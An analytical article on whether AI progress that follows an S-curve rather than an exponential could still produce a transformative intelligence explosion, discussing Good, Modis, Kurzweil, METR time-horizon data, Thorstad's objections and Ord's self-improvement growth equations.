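# Whether an intelligence explosion that levels off would still be transformative

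## The S-curve objection and the idea it is aimed at

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) to well above human level, driven by AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The idea dates from the 1960s. A common objection is that growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens. Critics infer that progress in AI will flatten too, and that no explosion will happen. The strength of this objection depends on when progress flattens and how capable AI is by then.

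### Good's argument for an explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

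An intelligence explosion requires repeated improvements, not just one better machine. In his abstract, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. The philosopher David Chalmers later laid out a version of the argument premise by premise. Toby Ord (2026) describes the sequence in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A first AI system creates a second, and the second creates a third. Because each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research, each should be able to build something more capable than itself. The argument depends heavily on that expectation. Good gave a reason to expect that a better designer will design better machines, but he did not estimate how much better they would be or how long each round would take.

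The process in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly. He applies it whether people still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and whether a system rewrites its own files or builds a new model from scratch. He also includes loops that soon stop producing gains, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. It has already happened to a small degree, since researchers have used AI to find a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices and to help write the code of new AI systems.

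Good proposed a mechanism and did not fit a curve to data, whereas the forecasts that first drew the S-curve objection extended trends. His conclusion that human intelligence would be left "far behind" also does not require machine intelligence to rise forever, because it only compares machines with people.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Let A be some measure of capability, t the time in years, and k a positive constant that sets the pace. In exponential growth the rate of increase is proportional to the level already reached:

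dA/dt = kA

Every doubling then takes the same amount of time. If k is 0.1, A grows by roughly 10% a year and doubles about every seven years, whether it is going from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

Hyperbolic growth is faster, because the percentage rate itself rises as A rises:

dA/dt = kA^m, with m greater than 1

The power m, called the feedback exponent, expresses how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Setting it to exactly 1 gives the exponential again. Suppose that m is 2, k is again 0.1 and A starts at 1. Growth begins at the same 10% a year, but the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the one after that fifteen months. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, and at the ten-year mark the formula gives an infinite value. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. According to *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from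 Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the writer Vernor Vinge was the first to apply the word to Good's explosion, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised it.

Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, adds a brake to the exponential:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling on A. While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. As A nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) describes the rate of growth as proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply this way, with births rising as the population grows until there is too little grass for each rabbit.

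Growth speeds up until the inflection point, where A is half of K, and then slows down. With k at 0.1, a starting level of 1 and a ceiling of 100, the S-curve is at 6.9 after 20 years and the matching exponential is at 7.4, a gap that noisy data would easily hide. After 46 years, the S-curve is at its inflection point of 50, while the exponential is at 99. After a century, the S-curve is just short of 100 and the exponential is above 22,000.

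### The objection as its proponents make it

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extends exponential trends in computing and other technologies to a singularity in 2045. Modis (2006) replied in *The Singularity Myth* that "nothing in nature follows a pure exponential." He argued that all natural growth follows the logistic curve and that an exponential describes only its early stages. Even a literal explosion, he wrote, has a beginning, a maturity and an end, and a sharply rising logistic curve fits it better than an exponential does. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a milder remark in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, that technologies tend to follow S-curves. More recently, Keller (2026) argued that technological growth follows a sigmoid (another word for an S-curve) and is now entering its linear phase, the nearly straight stretch in the middle.

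Carried over from technology in general to AI, the full argument has four premises:

1. AI capability, or the computing power behind it, has so far grown in a way that looks exponential.
2. All real growth that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and so has a ceiling.
3. By the time growth begins to look explosive, it has already reached at least a few per cent of its ceiling, so that a factor of less than 100 remains.
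4. An intelligence explosion would require growth without limit, or at any rate growth by far more than that factor.

Therefore there will be no intelligence explosion.

Premise 3 is Modis's distinctive contribution, though people who repeat the objection often stop at premise 2. Kurzweil had written of the "knee" of an exponential, the stage at which it starts to look explosive. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when you stretch the graph's vertical axis. But an S-curve has fixed reference points, its middle and its ceiling. He therefore took three well-known growth processes, marked where an observer might have seen a knee, and worked out how far up the S-curve that point lay. He repeated the exercise in 2012 and got somewhat different figures.

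| Growth process | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2006 | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 28%, or 8% with an earlier knee | 8% |
| US oil production (cumulative) | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per microprocessor (Moore's law) | about 3% | about 12.5% |

In 2006 Modis used his lowest figure to estimate a factor of about 30 between knee and ceiling, which he rounded up generously to "less than 100". By 2012 he had cut the estimate to 14 at most. His transistor figure depends on how many more generations of chips he assumed were possible. In 2006 he assumed five, relying on a statement by Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named. Five doublings make a factor of 32. In 2012 he assumed three, which make a factor of 8. The ceilings for population and oil were also fitted or forecast, since neither process had yet reached one. Modis also concedes that the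 position of a knee is subjective and has large uncertainties.

He has a second argument for the same premise. In the 2012 chapter, he argues that a growth process that has achieved less than a tenth of its final growth cannot have a serious impact on society, just as a seedling less than a tenth of the height of the grown tree is still vulnerable to rabbits. If so, anything that already makes a serious difference can grow to at most ten times its current level. When an S-curve reaches about 13% of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential overshoots it by 15%, and Modis thinks most people would agree that the two have diverged by then. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) called this his simplest and most fundamental argument.

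Modis calculated that, on Kurzweil's own trend, a supercomputer in 2045 would perform 6 × 10^23 operations per second. If 2045 is the knee of the curve, the ceiling is near 10^25. Kurzweil had forecast 10^50 and beyond, which is about 25 orders of magnitude higher.

Kurzweil granted that individual technologies saturate, but argued that new ones take over, so the chain of S-curves keeps the overall trend going. Modis responds that the chain's envelope is itself an S-curve and also saturates.

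### What the objection might establish

The conclusion "there will be no intelligence explosion" can mean at least three things: that AI growth will not be infinite, that it will slow soon, or that it will stop before it matters. Each claim requires different evidence.

Premises 1 and 2 alone imply that growth will not be infinite, and hardly anyone disputes this. Kurzweil accepted that his exponentials would eventually turn into S-curves. CITP's post finds no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. Some of Ord's equations reach infinity at a finite date, but he is not sure that anyone working in the field believes this will really happen. He expects the equations to stop matching reality before that date, perhaps because this kind of growth is also the start of a larger S-curve.

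Predicting that growth will slow soon means estimating when the inflection point will come. We can't infer that date from the existence of a ceiling, and the early data barely help, since an S-curve and an exponential look alike at that stage. In 2006, Modis expected major milestones in the history of technology to start coming less often sometime before 2045. By 2012, he thought the slowdown was about to begin, so the baby-boom generation would see more change in their lives than anyone before or after them. Keller's claim of a linear phase is similar but less exact.

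Whether growth will stop before it matters depends on how high the curve levels off, so a date for the inflection point does not settle it. When an S-curve begins to slow, half of its total rise is still to come. Growth could slow next year and still carry AI past the point at which it remakes the economy, or it could continue for decades and end below that point. Modis argued for a low ceiling, judging that a rise by a factor of 14 or less in any of the trends Kurzweil relied on would "fall short of becoming alarming". Kurzweil placed the ceiling beyond the singularity, so far off that he considered it irrelevant for practical purposes. Both men accept the S-curve but disagree about when it bends and how high it goes, and the dispute over an intelligence explosion is about those two questions.

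### "Transformative" and "human level"

Whether growth stops "before it matters" depends on a standard of what matters. The most widely used one comes from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder. There Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He added a more detailed test, which an AI technology can pass in any of three ways:

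- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages.
- It can itself be the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology of surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

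The bar for transformative AI is higher than readers tend to assume. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, blames this on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller than the first. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the original industrial revolution dwarfs the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. Keller offers reassurance by likening AI to the steam engine and the telephone, inventions that altered society and that society weathered. But if AI's effects matched those of the steam engine, it would be transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

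Human level, a separate standard, means the performance of the best human experts at a task, taken as one mind working at human speed. This is stricter than "high-level machine intelligence", which Karnofsky reports as a term for a system that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. It is far below "superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Specifying one mind at human speed separates the quality of the work from its quantity. A system whose best work equals that of the best human chemist is at human level in chemistry, even if ten thousand copies of it are running or it works at fifty times human speed.

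An AI could meet either standard without meeting the other. Karnofsky deliberately allowed for AI that lacks many human abilities but is still transformative because it is very good in a few important domains, such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them.

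## Whether an objection to fitted trends touches an argument from a mechanism

Kurzweil expected a singularity because certain curves had risen exponentially for a long time, whereas Good argued from a mechanism. An objection that defeats Kurzweil's argument may not defeat Good's.

### The two arguments side by side

Both arguments conclude that machines will far surpass people. Each needs three premises.

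| | Argument from a trend | Argument from a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Computing power and similar measures have grown exponentially for decades. | AI will become able to do AI research as well as the people who do it now. |
| Premise 2 | They will go on growing at that pace until some date, such as 2045. | A more capable AI researcher will build a more capable successor. |
| Premise 3 | Growth up to that date is enough to carry machines far beyond people. | The rounds will be quick, and the gains will last until AI is well above human level. |

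The S-curve objection is that premise 2 of the trend argument is false. The objection is serious because the only support for premise 2 is the past growth in premise 1, and the early part of an S-curve shows the same kind of growth. Kurzweil therefore needs another reason to think the growth will last until 2045, and he tries to supply one by claiming that new technologies take over from old ones.

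The mechanism argument has no premise about past growth, so someone could believe that AI has progressed slowly and unevenly and still accept all three premises. The claim that all growth eventually levels off is also compatible with premise 3, which only requires the gains to last until AI is well past human level. A critic has to claim that they run out before then.

The critic's one other option is to argue that progress under human researchers will level off before AI can do research as well as they do. Premise 1 would then be false, and the loop would never fully close. But the critic needs evidence for this, because it is also a claim about where the curve flattens.

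### Why a ceiling does not show in early data

The ceiling of an S-curve has almost no effect on its early part, so a critic is unlikely to find the ceiling by fitting one to the data so far.

Suppose two logistic curves both start at 1, with k at 0.1, so that both begin by growing at about 10% a year. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. After 23 years, the first stands at about 9.2 and the second at about 10.0, while a pure exponential would stand at 10. The first can still grow by a factor of 11 and the second by a factor of 1,000, yet their levels differ by only 8%, and their growth rates are 9.1% and 10.0% a year. By year 46 the two are easy to tell apart, at 50 and 99, but the lower curve is already at its inflection point.

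Anyone fitting such a curve must also estimate k from the same data, and a slightly higher k with a low ceiling looks much like a slightly lower k with a high ceiling. A few low readings at the end of the series can therefore pull the estimated ceiling down to just above the latest data.

Measurements of AI have errors much larger than 8%. The best-known series comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR (2026) has each model attempt software tasks several times, typically eight, and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20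 hours 25 minutes. Historically the error has been a factor of about two in each direction, which is also the gap between the two logistic curves at the 46-year mark. A single measurement this noisy could not reveal an S-curve before its inflection point, though a long series would do better.

### The Wharton forecast and what came after it

METR's original 2025 study found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR considered an S-curve but put the inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They took the 15 models in METR's data that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to horizon against release date. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

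How well each curve fits depends on how the error is measured. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of 50% counts the same for a four-minute horizon as for a four-hour one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which gives the latest and longest horizons by far the most weight. By that measure their S-curve fits much better, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. They concede that the comparison is unfair, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors.

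The inflection point lies at half the ceiling, so the fit implies that the horizon would never rise much above twice its June 2025 level.

They also built a second model, which includes a reason for the slowdown. It splits a model's horizon h into a base capability and an added capability for reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. On this account, larger models and more data drove progress until scaling became too expensive. Developers then began training models to reason step by step, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and this kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

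Ge and colleagues also prove that if capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, it grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate as the components saturate one by one, and levels off after the last inflection point. In such a model, exponential progress would continue only as long as new breakthroughs kept arriving.

Later models contradict the single S-curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

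| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |

The intervals overlap, but the best estimate more than doubled over about three months when growth should have been slowing. The Wharton preprint appeared on 9 February 2026, after METR had published its figure for Opus 4.5, but the preprint's data stop one model earlier.

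The two-part model is harder to judge because it predicted nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until July 2026, and METR's last logged update was on 8 May. The best score on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks rose from 153.1 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. That series has no obvious bend, but it also ends before the two-part model flattens.

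Ge and colleagues presented their forecast modestly, calling continued exponential growth plausible and saying that they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. *Position*, the paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICML, drops the question from the title and asserts that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. It also calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

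The objection that fitted trends are fragile has some merit, since the shape of the curve depends on the choice of measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But if equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps in difficulty, the horizon can grow exponentially, or its trend can bend, without ability doing the same. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the reliability of people on the same tasks, and on that measure finds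 some support for growth faster than exponential.

### Alexander's reply and the Lindy default

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten. The essay includes a mock hall of fame for trends that people had expected to flatten too soon. The Wharton forecast takes first place. Second place goes to the *World Energy Outlook*, which predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level out, and third to the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. Alexander accepts that all exponentials end, but complains that forecasters tend to place the bend at the time they are making the forecast.

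These cases show that the mistake is common, but he picked them because they were mistakes. Forecasts have also erred in the other direction. A well-known 1960 model projected that world population would grow hyperbolically to infinity by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. To know which error is more common, one would also have to count the forecasts that turned out right.

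Alexander's demand for a model of the process is a better argument. You can forecast the end of an epidemic if you know how fast the disease spreads, how soon people recover and how many are still susceptible. In his account of the airspeed record, a good engineer could have worked out that ramjets would reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and a good economist could have worked out that nobody would pay to develop their successor. He asks whether people who claim that AI will stop short of some worrying level have likewise worked out how fast data centres will grow and algorithms will improve, and whether they can say where existing models of AI progress go wrong.

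Alexander thinks a sceptic who treats AI as a black box should default to Lindy's law. Under this law, a process can be expected to last about as long again as it already has, because you probably haven't come upon it at a special moment. If a process has been running for t years, and you are equally likely to have come upon it at any point in its lifespan, the chance that it ends within another s years is s/(t + s). Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so t is 7. The median forecast is then seven more years, and the chance that the trend lasts less than two more years is 2/9, or 22%.

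The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant process is training models to reason, which began in 2024, t is only 2 and the chance of an end within two years is 50%. If it is growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which goes back at least to 1972, the chance is below 4%. Lindy's law provides no way to choose between these processes. Ge and colleagues would choose the first, because in their model each breakthrough has its own S-curve. To show that they are wrong, Alexander would need some understanding of how AI progress works, but the rule was meant for people without any such understanding.

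We are also probably not looking at a random moment. People are asking when AI progress will level off because it has become fast and expensive, and the expense could help end the trend. A fair test would check whether about half of many past trends continued for at least as long after the date of the forecast as they had before it. Alexander offers no such test, so 22% is best read as an illustration.

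Even if we accept the figure, it is the probability of any change in the trend's shape within two years, including a change to faster growth, and not the probability that AI levels off before it matters. AI would also make some progress before the trend broke. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Two more years at that pace would multiply it by nearly 50, or by about 11 at the older seven-month pace.

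### What would have to run out

The logistic curve also describes a mechanism. The rabbits run out of grass, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. In each case K depends on a stock or flow that one can try to measure. An objector who can say what plays this role in AI research is disputing premise 3 of the mechanism argument rather than only fitting a curve.

One candidate is the room to devote a larger share of computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. While that share was small, developers could increase reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power. Once the share is large, the two have to grow at about the same pace. *METR Time Horizons* considers a future in which the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 were a one-off of this kind, progress starts to slow in 2026, and the doubling time returns to seven months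 by 2027. We can check this forecast because it specifies a cause and a date. The slowdown it describes is much milder than a plateau, since horizons would still grow exponentially and would be about ten times longer than they would have been without the two fast years.

The corresponding claim in the Wharton paper is that breakthroughs might stop. That is harder to test, because nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain. Forecasting from the record of human researchers also means assuming that the search will go on much as before, whereas according to the mechanism argument, AI will join the search and get better at it. A critic of that argument needs to explain why better researchers would run out of ideas too.

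### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, tries to give such a reason. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improvement would then lead to a long period of accelerating growth. To show how much defenders of the hypothesis assume, he uses a model of Bostrom's in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

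Thorstad's first reason is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the believer, whereas Alexander put it on the sceptic. The two positions are compatible because Alexander was defending the continuation of an existing trend, while Thorstad is arguing against a rise far steeper than that trend. Lindy's law does not support such a rise.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and Moore's law held only because firms kept adding people and money. Thorstad argues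 that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

Thorstad's point about falling research productivity is probably his most important, but it does not settle the matter. Research productivity is the progress that a fixed amount of research effort yields, and in a self-improvement loop each new generation of AI adds to that effort. Semiconductors improved exponentially for decades while research productivity fell. Thorstad replies that the increase in labour and capital behind this progress was unsustainable, which is plausible when the labour is human. With AI doing the work, the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than productivity falls, which economists have tried to measure.

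His third and fourth reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be cut, the whole algorithm can get at most ten times faster. Mines, chip factories and power stations take time to build, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to expect ceilings and delays, but they don't by themselves show that the ceilings are low, and a tenfold gain in speed would still be large.

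Thorstad's last reason is that performance grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

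The choice of scale matters here again. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad challenges his opponents to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon is now a candidate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, computing power and time horizons have both historically grown three- to fourfold a year, which would make the horizon roughly proportional to computing power. But the measure answers Thorstad's challenge only in part, because it covers mainly software tasks and METR warns that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

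Thorstad then turns to the evidence philosophers have offered for the loop. Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis, a stronger form of premise 2, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. He supports it by noting that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, helped to produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. Thorstad calls this evidence "local rather than global" because it is a single point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but did not design computers.

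Bostrom takes the rate of improvement to be the design effort applied to AI divided by the difficulty of making further progress, and he lists reasons to expect high effort and low difficulty. For instance, an AI could learn from much larger collections of text or run on more hardware. Thorstad finds several of these developments plausible but sees no reason to think that any of them would keep producing gains for long. He also objects, as Riley Harris explains in *Summary*, to Bostrom's claim that roughly constant design effort doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. The effort was in fact rising steeply, so the doubling does not show that progress was easy.

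These criticisms show that premises 2 and 3 of the mechanism argument need much more support than Chalmers and Bostrom gave them, but the criticisms are weaker as evidence that AI will stop near human level. Thorstad disputes growth by several orders of magnitude, up to machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He grants that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A loop could stop producing gains long before it reached the level he disputes and still leave AI well above human level.

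### How fitted trends get into mechanism models

Good could state his argument without any numbers, but estimating how quickly the loop would run requires them, and they usually come from past data. The rate at which ideas become harder to find comes from records of spending and output, and the date at which AI could take over research comes from extending trends in what it can do. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, argued that METR's series might be rising faster than exponentially, towards infinity at a finite date.

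Such inputs can shift for reasons unrelated to AI. When METR replaced its set of tasks with a larger one in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR is cautious about extrapolating, and its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max projected performance only six months ahead, as an upper bound. A model of an intelligence explosion has to extrapolate much further, through many generations of AI that don't exist yet.

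The S-curve objection therefore applies to the mechanism argument, though in a narrower form. If we measure how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth while people still do most of the research, that measurement may no longer hold once AI does the work or the easier discoveries have been made. Thorstad's complaint about Chalmers applies to every model that sets the strength of this feedback from a short period of data. It also applies to the critic's figures, because the eighteen-fold fall in semiconductor productivity comes from a period when all the researchers were human, and applying it to AI researchers is an extrapolation.

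## What a ceiling does to the equations of self-improvement

Models of an intelligence explosion replace the fitted curve with a rule that gives the speed of improvement at each level of capability. The simplest rule is the feedback equation, dA/dt = kA^m. It has no ceiling for any value of m, so modellers who expect progress to level off have to add one. How they add it affects the result as much as how high they set it.

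### What the feedback exponent does

The table shows how many years A takes to grow from 1 to various levels, with k at 0.1. In every row, growth starts at 10% a year.

| m | Type of growth | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 10,000 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | slower than linear | 15 | about 50,000 | about 500 million | never |
| 0 | linear | 10 | 990 | 99,990 | never |
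| 0.5 | quadratic | 8.3 | 180 | 1,980 | never |
| 1 | exponential | 6.9 | 46 | 92 | never |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 6.7 | 37 | 60 | year 100 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 5 | 9.9 | just under 10 | year 10 |

When m is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed of improvement, so returns diminish. With m at 0.5, growth falls from 10% a year at the start to 1% a year when A is 100 and 0.1% when A is 10,000. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. But diminishing returns don't impose a ceiling. The speed never falls to zero, and A eventually passes any given level, even when m is −1, though the wait becomes extremely long.

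Economists have a standard account of where m comes from. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord starts from a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, which Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond. Because the exponent on A is below 1, technology cannot sustain even exponential growth if L stays fixed.

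Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures the efficiency of AI software. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power C multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the feedback equation with m equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up whenever λ is larger than β, so progress can accelerate even as ideas become steadily harder to find.

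Ord points out that this is strictly a model of an explosion in AI labour, since A measures efficiency, not intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Diminishing returns with and without a limit

Some critics have a stronger kind of diminishing returns in mind. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, imagined a system that improves itself forever, with each gain half the size of the last. If it starts at 1 and first gains 1/2, its level after many rounds is

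1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

which gets ever closer to 2 without reaching it. The system makes infinitely many improvements and never quite doubles its intelligence.

Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that gains can shrink forever and still add up to an infinite total. His example is the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

He added that a system's later discoveries might be more valuable than its earlier ones, because the system making them would have improved.

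In Walsh's series, each gain is half the remaining distance to 2, so the rule itself sets a ceiling at 2, and the gains shrink toward zero as the total approaches it. The harmonic series has no ceiling, but it grows extremely slowly, taking 83 terms to pass 5 and 12,367 to pass 10.

Whether a series has a limit is a poor guide to how far it gets in practice. Suppose a system starts at 1, gains 1/2 in the first round, and then gains 1% less each round than in the one before. It can never exceed 51. After 100 rounds it stands at 32.7, while a system following the harmonic series, which has no limit, stands at 5.2. The second system would eventually overtake the first, but only after more rounds than anyone could run.

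Neither series comes from data on AI. Walsh offered the halving as an illustration, not as a prediction that AI would plateau at human level. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway exponential growth would follow.

### Adding a ceiling to the feedback equation

Ord adds a ceiling to faster-than-exponential growth in the same way that the logistic curve adds one to exponential growth. He takes the speed of improvement without a ceiling, f(A), and subtracts a damping term that starts out tiny and grows faster than f(A) does. His example is f(A) squared, divided by a large constant. Improvement stops at the level where f(A) equals the constant. If f(A) is kA^m and K is the level at which growth stops, the equation becomes

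dA/dt = kA^m (1 − (A/K)^m)

With m at 1, this is the ordinary logistic curve.

If m is 2, k is 0.1 and the starting level is 1, A becomes infinite at year 10 without a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, A reaches 10 after 9.0 years, 50 after 9.9 years and 99 after 10.2 years. The ceiling removes the infinity but hardly changes A's path until A reaches about half the ceiling.

If the ceiling is 10,000 instead of 100, A reaches 99% of it after 10.0 years, no later than it reaches 99% of the lower ceiling. On an ordinary logistic curve with the same k, A reaches half the ceiling in year 46 if the ceiling is 100 and in year 92 if it is 10,000. When m is well above 1, raising the ceiling increases how far A grows but has little effect on when it gets there.

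Growth also starts to slow closer to the ceiling. An ordinary logistic curve has its inflection point at half the ceiling, but with m at 2 it is at 71%. In the example with a ceiling of 100, A takes less than a year to go from 10 to the inflection point. Anyone watching for a slowdown as a sign that the process is nearing its limit would see it only after most of the rise was over.

Ord concludes that a hyperbolic model will probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential one would, though not necessarily at a lower level. He doesn't consider it a flaw for a model to fit only briefly if it fits over many orders of magnitude.

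The damping could occur because a system is close to the best possible design, or its own size and complexity might become a strain long before that. Ord lists several ceilings, the highest of which is that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. Lower ceilings are set by the energy and matter within reach, silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data, and flaws in the AI that starts the process. He complains that discussions sometimes assume an explosion would stop only at the highest ceiling.

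Economists' growth models usually include no ceiling. Ord attributes this to the simple power laws the models use, so the lack of a ceiling in the equations is not evidence that AI has none.

Whether there is a ceiling can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a system gets 99% of tasks right, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. Its accuracy is levelling off at 100%, but the average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 and could keep rising without limit. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the second measure. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task that METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

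### Generation time

In the equations so far, improvement is continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and argues that it largely determines how explosive the process can be.

In the example with m at 2, A reaches infinity in year 10 if improvement is continuous. If instead a new system arrives once a year, and each year's gain depends on the level at the start of that year, A is only 6.1 after ten years. It still passes 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16, but it never becomes infinite, because a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, can't produce an infinite total. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

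Ord proves that a process of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

Capability can grow without limit in a finite time even if each round of self-improvement adds less than the last. Harmonic gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no upper limit to their sum, so they produce this growth if the rounds shorten fast enough. Walsh's gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never total more than 1, however short the rounds become.

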